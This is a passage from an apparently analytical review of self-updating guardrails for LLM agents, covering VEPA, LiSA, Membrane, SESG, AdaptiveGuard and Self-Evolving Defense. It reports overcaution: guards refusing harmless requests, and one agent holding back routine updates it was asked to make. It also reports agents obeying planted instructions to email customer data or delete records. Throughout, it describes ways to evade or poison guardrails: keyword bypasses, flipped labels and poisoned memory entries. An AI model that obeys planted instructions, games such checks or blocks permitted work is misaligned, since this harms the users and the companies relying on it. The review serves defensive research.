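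The code test may also have been easier than real work. The researchers had a language model write safe programs that resembled the unsafe ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so the safe programs were easy to separate from the unsafe ones. Real employees won't design their harmless work to avoid these predicates.

On a laptop, a complete repair took 20.1 seconds for code and 11.8 seconds for robots, which is fast enough to run every night or even after each new label. Labelling takes longer, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how few labelled sessions would be enough.

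### How VEPA turns a failure into a rule

VEPA describes each event in eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list, including "unknown". If the sales agent emailed customer contacts to an outsider, the record would list the data as confidential and the recipient as external. A small language model fills in any fields that the software can't read directly from the trace.

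A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision to allow or refuse. One of the paper's example rules refuses any event that sends confidential data to someone outside the organisation. If no rule applies, VEPA abstains, and the company needs a fallback, such as a language model that judges the event.

VEPA revises its rules after each batch of events, once people have said which decisions were right. A larger language model uses the failures to propose a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Software then checks that the patched rules use only valid fields and values, and that no two rules can give opposite decisions on the same event.

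For example, an existing rule might allow every email that answers a customer's support request. The new rule against sending confidential data outside would contradict it if a support reply contained such data. The verifier can find this conflict even if no such email has been sent, because it searches every allowed combination of field values. It rejects the patch and returns the conflicting case to the language model, which might then limit the older rule to public data.

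### Checking a patch against past decisions

VEPA also replays past events to see whether a patch would break decisions that used to be right. This is a regression check, a standard practice in software development. Let $C$ be the past events that the old policy decided correctly, with $y$ the right decision for event $e$, and let $G_\pi(e)$ be the decision of the patched policy $\pi$. The patch's regressions are

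$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \{(e,y) \in C : G_\pi(e) \neq y\}$$

VEPA gives each patch one score for the failures it repairs and another for the correct decisions it preserves, then picks the patch whose lower score is highest. It can therefore accept a patch that causes some regressions, which a strict check would reject. For example, a patch that scores 0.90 on repairs and 0.85 on preservation beats one that scores 0.80 and 0.95, because its lower score is 0.85 rather than 0.80, even though the second patch breaks fewer correct decisions. The search tries up to 30 patches per update and keeps several promising ones, so it can build on different trade-offs between repair and preservation.

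Even the chosen patch doesn't take effect at once. Each rule must first have enough labelled events in its favour, including past ones. VEPA estimates the rule's error rate from the number of labels that support and contradict it, and activates the rule when the median estimate is at most 5%. With $s$ supporting labels and no contradictions, this requires

$$1 - 0.5^{1/(s+1)} \le 0.05$$

which means at least 13 supporting labels. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. VEPA deactivates a rule if later feedback pushes its estimated error rate back above 5%.

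Thirteen labels are fairly weak evidence. Under VEPA's statistical model, a rule that has just qualified has a 49% chance of an error rate above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting labels. The estimate may also be too optimistic, since some of the labels that support a rule also led the language model to write it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using only feedback that arrives after a rule is written, though rules would then take longer to activate.

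### What "verified" covers

The word "verified" in VEPA's full title applies to a smaller part of the system than a reader might expect.

| Property | Does the verifier guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Every rule uses valid fields, operators and values | Yes |
| No two rules give opposite decisions on any event that the fields can describe | Yes |
| The same record and the same rules always give the same decision | Yes, as a result of the first two |
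| Earlier correct decisions survive a patch | No, the search weighs losses against repairs |
| A rule's decision is right | No, this rests on the labels |
| The record describes the event correctly | No, a language model may have filled it in |
| The fallback makes the right decision | No |

A rule can therefore pass verification and still be dangerous. Suppose a rule allows any email whose recipient isn't "external". If the language model can't identify the recipient, it enters "unknown", and the rule allows the email. VEPA's instructions warn the model that writes the rules about this flaw, but a rule with the flaw still has valid fields and may have no conflicts.

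The fixed fields also limit what VEPA can learn. If they don't distinguish a customer who receives their own contact details from a rival who receives the whole list, no rule can allow one email and refuse the other until someone adds a field. AutoSpec has the same limitation with its predicates, although the mistakes it can't fix may show an expert which predicate is missing.

### VEPA's results

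Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded traces from three benchmarks, including ATBench, on which detectors of tool-call attacks did poorly. Each guardrail judged a batch of unseen traces, received the correct labels for half of them, and revised its rules or memory before the next batch. The comparison included a language model without memory, two traditional rule-learning methods, and AGrail and LiSA, which store lessons in ordinary language.

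VEPA's final F1, averaged over allowing and refusing, was 0.81 on the safety part of the ASSEBench benchmark and 0.76 on ATBench, which was 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative. These scores count only events that VEPA's active rules covered, which by the end were about 80% and 88% of new events. The other methods were scored on the same events, but VEPA's evidence test partly determined which events those were, and it favours events on which the labels agree. A hybrid in which a language model judged the uncovered events also beat the alternatives, which is better evidence for the system as a whole.

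The rules are easy to read and never contradict each other, but their accuracy is still low for a guardrail that refuses actions automatically. The paper gives no separate false positive rate, but an F1 of 0.76 on balanced data means roughly a quarter of decisions are wrong. If the error rate were the same for safe and unsafe events, and one event in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 0.3% of refusals would be justified.

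On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, VEPA's patches turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for one of the traditional rule learners. Even with VEPA's lower rate, a company couldn't assume that an update leaves all its old protections intact.

| Share of events with feedback | VEPA's F1 | Best alternative's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
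| 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.80 |

If the stream contained every trace in the three benchmarks, 5% feedback is about 165 labels. A company could collect that many, but roughly half of the benchmark traces are unsafe, and a real company might need years to find 80 unsafe sessions. With fewer labels, VEPA's rules probably also cover fewer events. The table doesn't show this drop in coverage because the scores again appear to count only covered events.

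Checking a rule with three conditions takes about 0.25 milliseconds, but the language model that fills in the fields takes much longer. The paper doesn't report how long an update takes. Each update involves up to 30 proposals from a large model. If each proposal took 20 seconds, an update would take up to ten minutes, which is acceptable because it runs in the background.

### EVOLVE and guardrails written as code

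*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, which accumulates programs instead of rules. A language model analyses each request, writes a short Python check for the risk it identifies, and merges the check with a similar one from its library. A second model call audits the code for logical errors and ten common security weaknesses. If the check fails, EVOLVE tries to repair it up to three times and discards it if the repairs don't work. EVOLVE had the highest F1 in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four language models, scoring between 0.87 and 0.92. Judging from the published scores, it flagged roughly 6% to 12% of safe traces on the R-Judge benchmark. It would also be slow as an inline check, because most decisions need several model calls and only about a third of the samples in one test took less than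 ten seconds.

The audit is useful because code meant to protect an agent can itself be unsafe. Human reviewers found weaknesses in 21% to 27% of the checks before the audit and in 6% to 8% afterwards. But the audit doesn't replay past cases, so a merged check could miss something that the older version caught. The audit also left a gap in one of the paper's own examples, a check that flags emails about medical or genetic data unless the text of the action contains a word such as "encrypt" or "secure". An attacker could get past this check by writing "secure" in the email.

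### Reading, testing and undoing a rule

That gap supports the argument, made for both AutoSpec and VEPA, that readable rules are safer to update. Anyone who reads the email check can see the problem, but couldn't find it in a neural network's weights. The repaired phone-number rule has a similar gap. A query for the maximum phone number among customers with a given name returns only an aggregate, so the exception allows it, even though the result is that customer's number. None of the 50 labelled sessions contained such a query, and the rule's score of 0.95 doesn't reflect the problem. A database specialist who read the exception might notice it.

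Ma and colleagues had ten practitioners rate AutoSpec's rules and a language model's explanations on a 5-point scale. The rules scored 4.97 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, while the explanations scored 3.45 and 2.73. These ratings show that people like such rules and feel able to edit them. However, the participants already knew which sessions were safe and were not asked to find a faulty rule, and finding a bad exception among 200 rules is a harder task.

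Neither AutoSpec's nor VEPA's update procedure requires a person to approve a change. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that requires approval. The system uses rules to correct an agent's output, and the example agent processes invoices. An expert describes a correction in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a rule, tests it for unintended matches on other cases, and asks the expert to approve it. Permanent changes to the agent or its core rules need approval from several people, which makes it harder for one employee to add a malicious rule.

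Mistakes in explicit rules are also easier to undo, once the company notices them. If the exception for aggregates turns out to be a mistake, someone can delete it and leave the rest of the rule alone. In TraceAegis, the company would have to notice the bad training trace and then rebuild the profile to undo its effect.

Replaying past cases helps only if future cases resemble them. If a revised rule blocks all 20 of a company's recorded attempts to export the customer list, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar future attempts, at the 95% confidence level. If future attempts take a new form, the test provides no assurance. Both systems' scoring would also allow a patch to let one dangerous case through if it fixed enough others. A company could at least keep a set of cases that must never get through, such as the email to an outsider, and reject any patch that allows one of them.

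### Wrong and hostile feedback

The labels can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that they could come from people who approve or reject an agent's tool calls. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all such requests, so many "safe" labels may reflect habit more than judgement. If reviewers had mistakenly labelled the two exports of customer emails as safe, the phone-number rule would score 0.94 after the first edit instead of 0.84. AutoSpec would then have no missed sessions to repair, and the rule could continue to allow such exports.

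Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on human labels, but they report no test with incorrect or malicious ones. They expect to improve the rules by adding attacks from red-team exercises as examples. This helps when those attacks are labelled correctly, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who supplies the labels. A guardrail can also learn bad rules without an attacker. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence learned needless restrictions from its own mistaken judgements of harm.

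Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA with wrong labels. When they reversed 10% of the labels at random, its final F1 on the mixed stream was 0.81 instead of 0.86, still ahead of AGrail at 0.77 and LiSA at 0.76. In a second test, they corrupted 10% of the labels, all on prompt injections, and VEPA reached 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. This result is encouraging, but the score covers every kind of event, and the paper doesn't report a separate one for injections. VEPA could have become much worse at stopping them with little change in the overall score.

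The tests also did not include an attacker who targets a single rule. VEPA's evidence test counts labels without considering who supplied them, so an employee whose feedback counts could help activate a permissive rule with 13 consistent labels. Switching off a protective rule would be even easier. If a rule that refuses exports had 20 supporting labels, one false report that it had blocked legitimate work would make it inactive, because it would then need about 32 supporting labels. The decision would return to the fallback language model, which might still refuse the export.

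## LiSA, Membrane and SESG: guardrails that learn after release

VEPA can learn only the distinctions that its eight fields can express. A guardrail that stores its lessons in ordinary language or in a model's weights doesn't have that limit, but what it has learned is harder to check. LiSA and Membrane keep a written memory that a language model reads before making a decision. SESG and AdaptiveGuard retrain the model that makes the decision. Their published tests use conversations, privacy scenarios and harmful tasks rather than database queries.

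### How LiSA generalises a report

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard model with fixed weights to allow or refuse each action. Users report the guard's mistakes, and at the end of each day a larger language model reads the reports and writes up to three broad policies, leaving out names and other details specific to one case.

Suppose the guard stops the sales agent from emailing a customer the date of a public trade fair, because the email also concerns a confidential account. The salesperson reports the mistake. The larger model might then write a policy that staff may send public information to outsiders as long as it reveals nothing confidential. This policy would also cover a published price list, even though nobody has reported a mistake about one.

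A policy this broad can be wrong in particular cases, so LiSA also writes local rules. It looks for groups of similar past cases that had different correct answers. For example, it may have been right to email a customer's address to a delivery firm but wrong to email it to a marketing firm. LiSA then writes one narrow rule for allowing such emails and one for refusing them, and lists the details that separate the two. Software writes these rules from a fixed template, without using a language model.

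When the agent proposes a new action, LiSA retrieves up to two broad policies and two local rules that are similar in meaning to it. The guard model judges whether each one applies and then makes its decision. If LiSA finds nothing suitable, the guard decides as it would without a memory. The guard therefore treats the policies as advice, whereas VEPA's rules determine the decision. A bad policy does less damage as a result, but the guard can also ignore a good one.

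### How much evidence a policy needs

LiSA is conservative mainly because it withholds a broad policy from the guard until enough reports support it. It counts the reports that support the policy, $s$, and those that contradict it, $c$, and uses them to estimate how often the policy gives the right answer. The guard sees the policy only if

$$Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big) \ge 0.55$$

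The left-hand side is a cautious estimate of the policy's accuracy, chosen so that the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of being lower. With no contradictions, it equals $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. Four supporting reports give 0.549, which just fails, and five give 0.607. One contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting reports, and two raise it to about nine. Without contradictions, a simple success rate would be 100% whether a policy had one supporting report or fifty.

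Five reports are still weak evidence. Under LiSA's statistical model, a policy that has just qualified has a 53% chance of being wrong more than 10% of the time. VEPA requires at least 13 supporting labels, although its rules have more power. Kim and colleagues describe the 0.55 threshold as a starting point that each company should adjust.

The way LiSA counts reports weakens the test further. When it creates a new policy, it counts every report from that day whose correct answer matches the policy's as support, whatever the report was about. Suppose users report eight wrongly blocked emails and one leak on the same day. Any permissive policy written that evening starts with eight supporting reports and one contradiction, so the guard can use it the next morning, even if only one of the eight emails was related to the policy. Because users notice blocked work much more readily than leaks,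 permissive policies would probably pass this test more easily than restrictive ones.

Local rules don't have to pass the test. Two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create a pair of local rules, so one false report and one similar correct report could add a rule that allows a harmful action. LiSA does show the guard how many cases support each rule, which may limit the damage.

### LiSA with wrong labels

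Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day. Two of their three benchmarks test judgments about whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate in a given situation, which are close to the decisions a data agent's guardrail makes. The third, AgentHarm, contains harmful tasks for agents. After each simulated day, they tested the guard on separate cases. They also randomly reversed some of the reported labels. The table gives the final F1, averaged over the allow and refuse classes and over the three benchmarks.

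| What the guard can consult | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA's policies and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When the labels were correct, the local rules mattered most. Removing them reduced LiSA's score to 0.931, while removing the evidence test left it at 0.959. The evidence test became important when 20% of the labels were wrong. Without it, LiSA scored 0.854, no better than a memory containing only broad policies.

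These results are encouraging, but the simulated reports were unusually helpful. LiSA received a report about every mistake the guard made, including leaks that real users might have missed. It received no reports about correct decisions, and each case had only two possible answers, so reversing a report's label just made it agree with the guard's mistake. The test therefore contained no false complaints about correct decisions, such as the one the departing analyst would send after the guardrail blocked an export of the customer list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports can be late, related to one another or systematically wrong.

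Roughly 4% of LiSA's decisions are wrong even at its best score. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, only about 2.5% of its refusals would be justified, by the same calculation as for VEPA.

### Membrane stores harmful and harmless requests together

LiSA adds a local rule after similar cases turn out to have different answers. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds that contrast into every memory entry. Its guardrail screens requests to catch jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Earlier guardrails with a memory stored only attacks and tended to refuse harmless requests that resembled them.

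An entry for a data agent might look like this. The example is invented, but the structure follows Membrane's.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Attack strategy | Persuasion by claiming authority |
| Requested action | Export customers' contact details |
| Harm | Disclosure of personal data |
| Refuse if | The user claims to be an auditor and wants the full list sent to an outside address |
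| Allow if | An auditor wants to know how many customers have a phone number on file |
| Condition for using the tool safely | The result contains no contact details |

Membrane sorts attacks by strategy rather than topic, with eight named strategies and a category for everything else. An entry about someone posing as an auditor could help with a request for patient records from someone posing as a doctor, because both use the same strategy.

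To learn, Membrane needs a harmful request and a similar harmless one. It checks whether the guard let the harmful request through or refused the harmless one. A language model then decides whether to create, revise or delete a memory entry, or change nothing, and writes any new text. Ordinary software rejects near-duplicates and entries with missing parts, and limits the memory to 200 entries.

When a new request arrives, Membrane compares its embedding with those of the entries and retrieves the 15 closest. A language model labels each one "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and Membrane normally discards those labeled "does not apply". The guard model reads the remaining entries along with the request and decides whether to let the agent begin.

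The pairs reduced over-refusal. In one comparison on AgentHarm, Membrane refused 6.3% of harmless tasks with paired learning and 26.2% without it. In the main AgentHarm tests, it refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, while competing guardrails refused 28% to 85%. But Membrane let through 53% of the harmful tasks disguised with persuasion, and more than 40% for two other kinds of jailbreak. Some competing guardrails stopped far more attacks, but they also refused most of the harmless tasks.

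Membrane can improve while in use. In another test, Choi and colleagues left one kind of attack out of the initial memory, then sent the guard a stream of those attacks mixed with harmless requests. A separate model judged each outcome, so no human labeling was needed. For persuasion attacks on AgentHarm, the success rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5% by the end of the stream, while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The researchers took the harmless half of each pair from the benchmark, but a company would have to find or generate a suitable harmless request for every new attack.

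Membrane checks the request before the agent starts, so it would miss an instruction hidden in the account notes. A company could run it again on every tool response, but each check took about 13 to 15 seconds on the researchers' hardware, so twelve checks would add nearly three minutes to a session. Removing the model that discards irrelevant entries cut each check to about 2.4 seconds but made the guard slightly less accurate.

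### Poisoning Membrane's memory

If a guardrail writes its own memory, attackers can try to corrupt it. Choi and colleagues built a clean memory from 80 pairs of requests and attacked it in two ways. One attacker controlled the feedback but couldn't see inside the system, so each poisoned lesson had to pass through Membrane's normal learning process. The other could write entries directly into the memory.

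Each attacker tried two tactics. One was to label harmless requests as harmful, which should make the guard refuse legitimate work. The other was to label harmful requests as harmless, which should let attacks through. The table shows results at a 20% poisoning rate, with a separate clean baseline for each tactic.

| Tactic and measure | Clean memory | Poisoned feedback | Direct writes, full weight | Direct writes, low weight |
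|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless labelled harmful: false refusals | 10.8% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |
| Harmful labelled harmless: attack success | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful labelled harmless: false refusals | 5.0% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Poisoned feedback raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The percentages are consistent with about 240 test requests, in which case the increase is one additional successful attack. Poisoned entries were retrieved for only 2.3% to 7.5% of requests, and the model that checks relevance removed 33% to 40% of them. The guard also treats entries as background information, so a poisoned entry that reaches it doesn't determine its decision.

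Over-refusal was the larger problem, especially when the attacker could write to the memory directly. Membrane's repair is to give entries from unvetted sources less weight when it ranks them. The score of an entry $m$ for a request $x$ is

$$w_m\left(1-\frac{D(x,m)}{2}\right)$$

where $w_m$ is the entry's weight and $D$ is the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. An unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 scores at most 0.1, even if it matches the request perfectly. A trusted entry with a weight of 1 scores 0.5 even if it has nothing to do with the request. The poisoned entries therefore never reached the guard, and its behaviour returned almost exactly to the clean baseline.

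With a weight of 0.1, and as long as the memory contains enough trusted entries, a correct lesson from an unvetted source has no more effect than a poisoned one until someone approves it. The repair also doesn't cover poisoned feedback, because entries from the normal learning process receive full weight. If Membrane gave those entries low weight too, it could no longer learn without a reviewer. Low weights might also help repair the defence attacked in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, but they would involve the same trade-off.

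As in VEPA's test with wrong labels, the average results could hide a successful attack on one target, such as an export of the customer list. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard's instructions and writes the "allow if" part of an entry to exploit them.

### How SESG finds a new threat

SESG changes the guard model itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor uses it to update a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. The guard screens a user's request, either alone or with its answer. It doesn't screen database queries or sequences of tool calls, so the paper offers evidence on how to retrain a guardrail in a real company but not on how well it would protect a database.

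Two kinds of failure lead to an update. The first is a new way of disguising a familiar harmful request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese. Sangfor's blue team, the employees who defend its systems, collects these techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. The second is a new category of harmful content, such as help with gambling, written in ordinary language. Customers report most of these, and SESG also searches for them automatically.

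The search gives each conversation $x$ a novelty score based on its ten nearest neighbours in the guard's training data:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in \mathrm{NN}_{10}(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the conversation's embedding. If the training data contain nothing about gambling, even the ten closest examples will be fairly far from a question about baccarat, and the score will be high. SESG scores each training example against the others in the same way and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It recalculates the threshold after every update, so a category stops looking new once the guard has learned it.

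The threshold is set so that about 1% of conversations that resemble the training data would exceed it. At a company with 100,000 such conversations a day, about 1,000 would exceed it daily without posing a new threat. SESG therefore groups the conversations that exceed the threshold by meaning and refers a group to the blue team only when it contains at least 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

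Requiring 30 similar conversations is sensible when the next step is to retrain a model, but it means the search misses rare attacks, such as a single planted email that extracts a customer list. A new business project could easily produce 30 similar but harmless questions, which is why the human decision matters.

### From thirty examples to a new guard

Once the blue team has confirmed a threat, SESG generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, language models work out the rewriting rules and apply them to labeled requests that Sangfor already has. They rewrite harmless requests too, so the guard can learn that classical Chinese isn't dangerous in itself. For a new category, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. For example, the set includes requests for advice on quitting gambling as well as requests for help with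 placing bets, so the guard can't classify requests correctly by topic alone.

Other software checks the format and labels. SESG then rebalances the examples according to where the current guard goes wrong. The guard judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard makes at least one mistake or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. For each label, the number it keeps is

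$$H + \min(\rho H,\,E)$$

where $H$ and $E$ are the numbers of hard and easy examples. The fraction $\rho$ is 0.25 for the label the guard handles worse and 0.5 for the label it handles better.

Suppose the guard misses many requests for gambling help, so that 1,200 of the 2,000 harmful examples are hard, compared with 600 of the 2,000 harmless ones. SESG keeps all the hard examples and 300 others from each group, for a total of 1,500 harmful and 900 harmless examples. The new guard trains more on the kinds of requests the old one missed, and the extra harmless examples keep it from flagging too many harmless requests.

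In the real gambling update, reversing the two fractions raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 8.0%. Rebalancing gave a slightly higher F1 than training on all 4,000 examples (98.6% against 97.3%), but for an update on role-play jailbreaks the two F1 scores were nearly equal. The clearest benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later update because SESG keeps the examples from earlier ones.

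Each update trains a new guard from the original base model on all the retained data. If the result is bad, Sangfor can discard it and keep using the previous version. The new guard goes into use if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. A very low score sends SESG back to generate new data, and scores between very low and passing can trigger a second stage of training.

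The five-point limit applies to the change since the previous version, so small losses could add up over several updates. That didn't happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail. The guard's F1 on classical Chinese was 96.7% after the first update and 96.2% after the sixth.

### What 16 to 24 hours includes

A typical SESG update takes about 16 hours. The blue team spends two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. Generating the data takes five hours, checking and rebalancing it takes three, and training takes six. The second stage of training adds about eight hours. Sangfor's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours for each threat.

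The 16 to 24 hours begin when the blue team starts working on the threat. They don't include the time to notice the threat or collect 30 examples, and Sangfor also reviews each new version before release. A customer could therefore remain exposed for much longer than a day.

Over two months between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats, meaning that the new guard passed Sangfor's tests, though it did not necessarily stop every attack. The remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the blue team after two failed attempts. The final guard also did fairly well on three sets of attacks that the researchers reproduced from other groups' papers and left out of training, with F1 scores between 92.4% and 97.1%.

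This is some of the best evidence that a guardrail can keep learning in real use, because failures in production triggered the updates. But Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, which reports no poisoning test. Ming and colleagues say they keep the human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison. That is plausible, provided the reviewer can recognise a misleading set of examples.

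### AdaptiveGuard and updates that start themselves

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) update the guard without waiting for a human decision. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant needed protection from jailbreaks. The guard is a small model with 137 million parameters, and an update starts as soon as a prompt looks out of distribution, meaning unlike the guard's training data.

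AdaptiveGuard measures how far a prompt's features $f(x)$ lie from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt, and takes the smaller distance:

$$d(x)=\min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, so a difference in a feature that varies a lot counts for less. If the distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training data, AdaptiveGuard updates the guard with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

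Each update step takes 0.6 seconds, and the guard needed a median of two steps to reach its best performance on a new kind of jailbreak. The slowest kind to adapt to took 38 steps, or about 23 seconds. After the updates, the guard's F1 on ordinary prompts was still about 85%.

But every prompt used for an update in those tests was a known jailbreak that the detector had already flagged correctly, and a company wouldn't have that advantage. In a separate detection test, AdaptiveGuard recognised 95.5% of jailbreaks as unusual, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 97 of every 100 updates would start from a harmless prompt. A person or another system would therefore have to label the prompts correctly, and the 0.6 seconds don't include that step.

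The detector can also miss a threat completely. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it didn't detect two new categories of misinformation because the text looked ordinary. Its F1 on those categories was 18.8% and 70.1%, compared with about 99% for SESG's final guard. AdaptiveGuard competes with their own system, but they gave it the full set of training examples for the four threats it detected.

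### Memory and retraining compared

The table compares what each system needs before a lesson takes effect.

| System | Time to learn | Evidence needed | How to undo a lesson | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Until the end of the day | About five supporting reports for a broad policy, or two conflicting cases for a local rule | Remove the reports and the policies drawn from them, then rebuild the memory | Users report mistakes |
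| Membrane | Between one request and the next | One harmful request and a similar harmless one | Delete the entry | None required if a model judges the outcomes |
| SESG | 16–24 hours | At least 30 examples | Return to the previous version, or remove the data and retrain | About two hours to confirm the threat and prepare examples |
| AdaptiveGuard | About a second for a typical attack | One unusual prompt, though most attacks needed at least two | Remove the added weights, which hold all the lessons together | None described, but the prompts need correct labels |

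Memory is usually easier to correct than a trained model. An administrator can read and delete a wrong entry in Membrane without changing the others. Removing one lesson from a trained model means finding the data behind it and training again. SESG makes this manageable by keeping its data and starting from the same base model each time. AdaptiveGuard leaves the original weights unchanged, so an administrator could remove everything it has learned, but could not remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

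A lesson stored in memory also tends to affect fewer decisions than one learned through fine-tuning, because the guard consults it only for similar requests. Choi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a guard on the same interactions that Membrane stored. On a kind of attack it hadn't seen before, the fine-tuned guard let through only 0.9% of harmful requests but refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless ones. Membrane, learning as the requests arrived, let through 12.7% of harmful requests and refused 3.6% to 5.4% of harmless ones. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look suspicious and some harmful ones, the fine-tuned guard refused 52.5% of the harmless requests and Membrane refused 9.1%.

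This comparison is evidence against quick retraining on a small set of attacks, but it may not apply to retraining in general. SESG mixes its new examples with all the older data and includes many harmless requests close to the boundary with harmful ones. Its F1 on XSTest rose from 79.7% to 82.7% over six updates. A retrained guard can also make each decision faster than Membrane because it doesn't have to search a memory.

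The choice depends partly on how often an attack is likely to recur. Membrane can respond to a single attack, while SESG acts only after there are 30 examples. If an attack becomes common, it may be worth spending a day training the guard to recognise many variations of it. A company could use both, blocking a new attack with a memory entry while it prepares and tests a retrained guard.

### Which of them learn in real time

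All four guardrails can check a request before the agent acts on it, so their checks can run in real time. Their learning counts as real-time only if a guardrail can apply what it learns from an attack while that attack is still going on.

Membrane meets that standard because it can change its memory after one request and use the new entry for the next, although its checks are slow and it may learn the wrong lesson from an automatic judge. AdaptiveGuard's weight updates are also fast enough, but its tests show real-time learning only for jailbreaks that someone has already identified. LiSA learns only daily. SESG's 16-hour update is much faster than the process it replaced, but it still leaves enough time for a thief to copy a customer list many times.

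Even Membrane can add an entry only after it evaluates the outcome of an attempt, so the entry can stop later attempts but not the first.

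## Poisoning a self-evolving defence

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) learns only from harmful sessions, whereas Membrane learns from pairs of harmful and similar harmless requests. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes how SED turns successful attacks on an agent into written security policies without retraining the model. Two months later, Aymen Noor and Honglu Jiang of Miami University reported in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that a single real attack could make SED write a policy that also blocked users' legitimate requests.

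### How SED turns an attack into a policy

SED works around an agent whose weights stay fixed. Each session goes through five steps:

1. Retrieve. SED compares the user's request with its stored policies and copies up to three of the closest into the agent's instructions, along with any more general policy that covers them.
2. Act. The agent carries out the task.
3. Judge. A language model reads the finished trace and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it didn't, SED stores nothing.
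4. Write. If it did, a language model writes up to three policies that would have prevented the harm.
5. File. SED places each new policy in a tree. It can merge near-duplicates, or group related policies under a more general one.

A policy specifies the situations it covers, the signs of a violation and the right response. Suppose the sales agent has emailed customer contacts to an outsider because of the instruction in the account notes. SED might then store a policy that covers emails containing customer data. The sign of a violation would be a request from a document rather than the user, and the response would be to ignore the request and finish the user's task.

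The judge decides whether SED stores a new policy. It checks whether a session was harmful, but the published procedure doesn't check before storing the resulting policy whether it would also block harmless sessions. The model that writes the policy is told to make it specific, but it normally works from the attack without a legitimate session for comparison.

### SED's results on benchmarks

For each benchmark, Le and colleagues started SED with an empty memory and let it learn as the sessions arrived. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

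| Attack | No defence | Best of four other defences | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks | 49.0% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Instructions planted in a customer-records system | 86.7% | 33.3% | 21.5% |
| Malicious user of the customer-records system | 96.7% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreaks that adapt to the defence | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |

SED achieved this with little loss of performance on legitimate tasks. The customer-records agent completed 87.1% of harmless tasks without SED and 86.6% with it. The largest loss was on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, where the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

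The agent for customer records is the closest to a data agent, and about one in five planted instructions still worked against it. In one published failure, the agent sent a customer's feedback, email address and company name to an outside account. In another example, an email told the agent to delete two sales opportunities worth $223,000 in total. The agent deleted them without SED but asked for confirmation first with it. However, with SED it also held back routine updates the sales team had requested in a separate email.

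The AgentDojo result may depend on an advantage that a company wouldn't have. According to Noor and Jiang, the code released for that test uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which sessions SED learns from, whereas Le and colleagues describe a judge that never receives the answers. If the published run used the released code, SED had a perfect write gate, and the 0.4% is its result when no session is mislabelled. Noor and Jiang used SED's own judge in their experiments.

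### From a real attack to an overly broad policy

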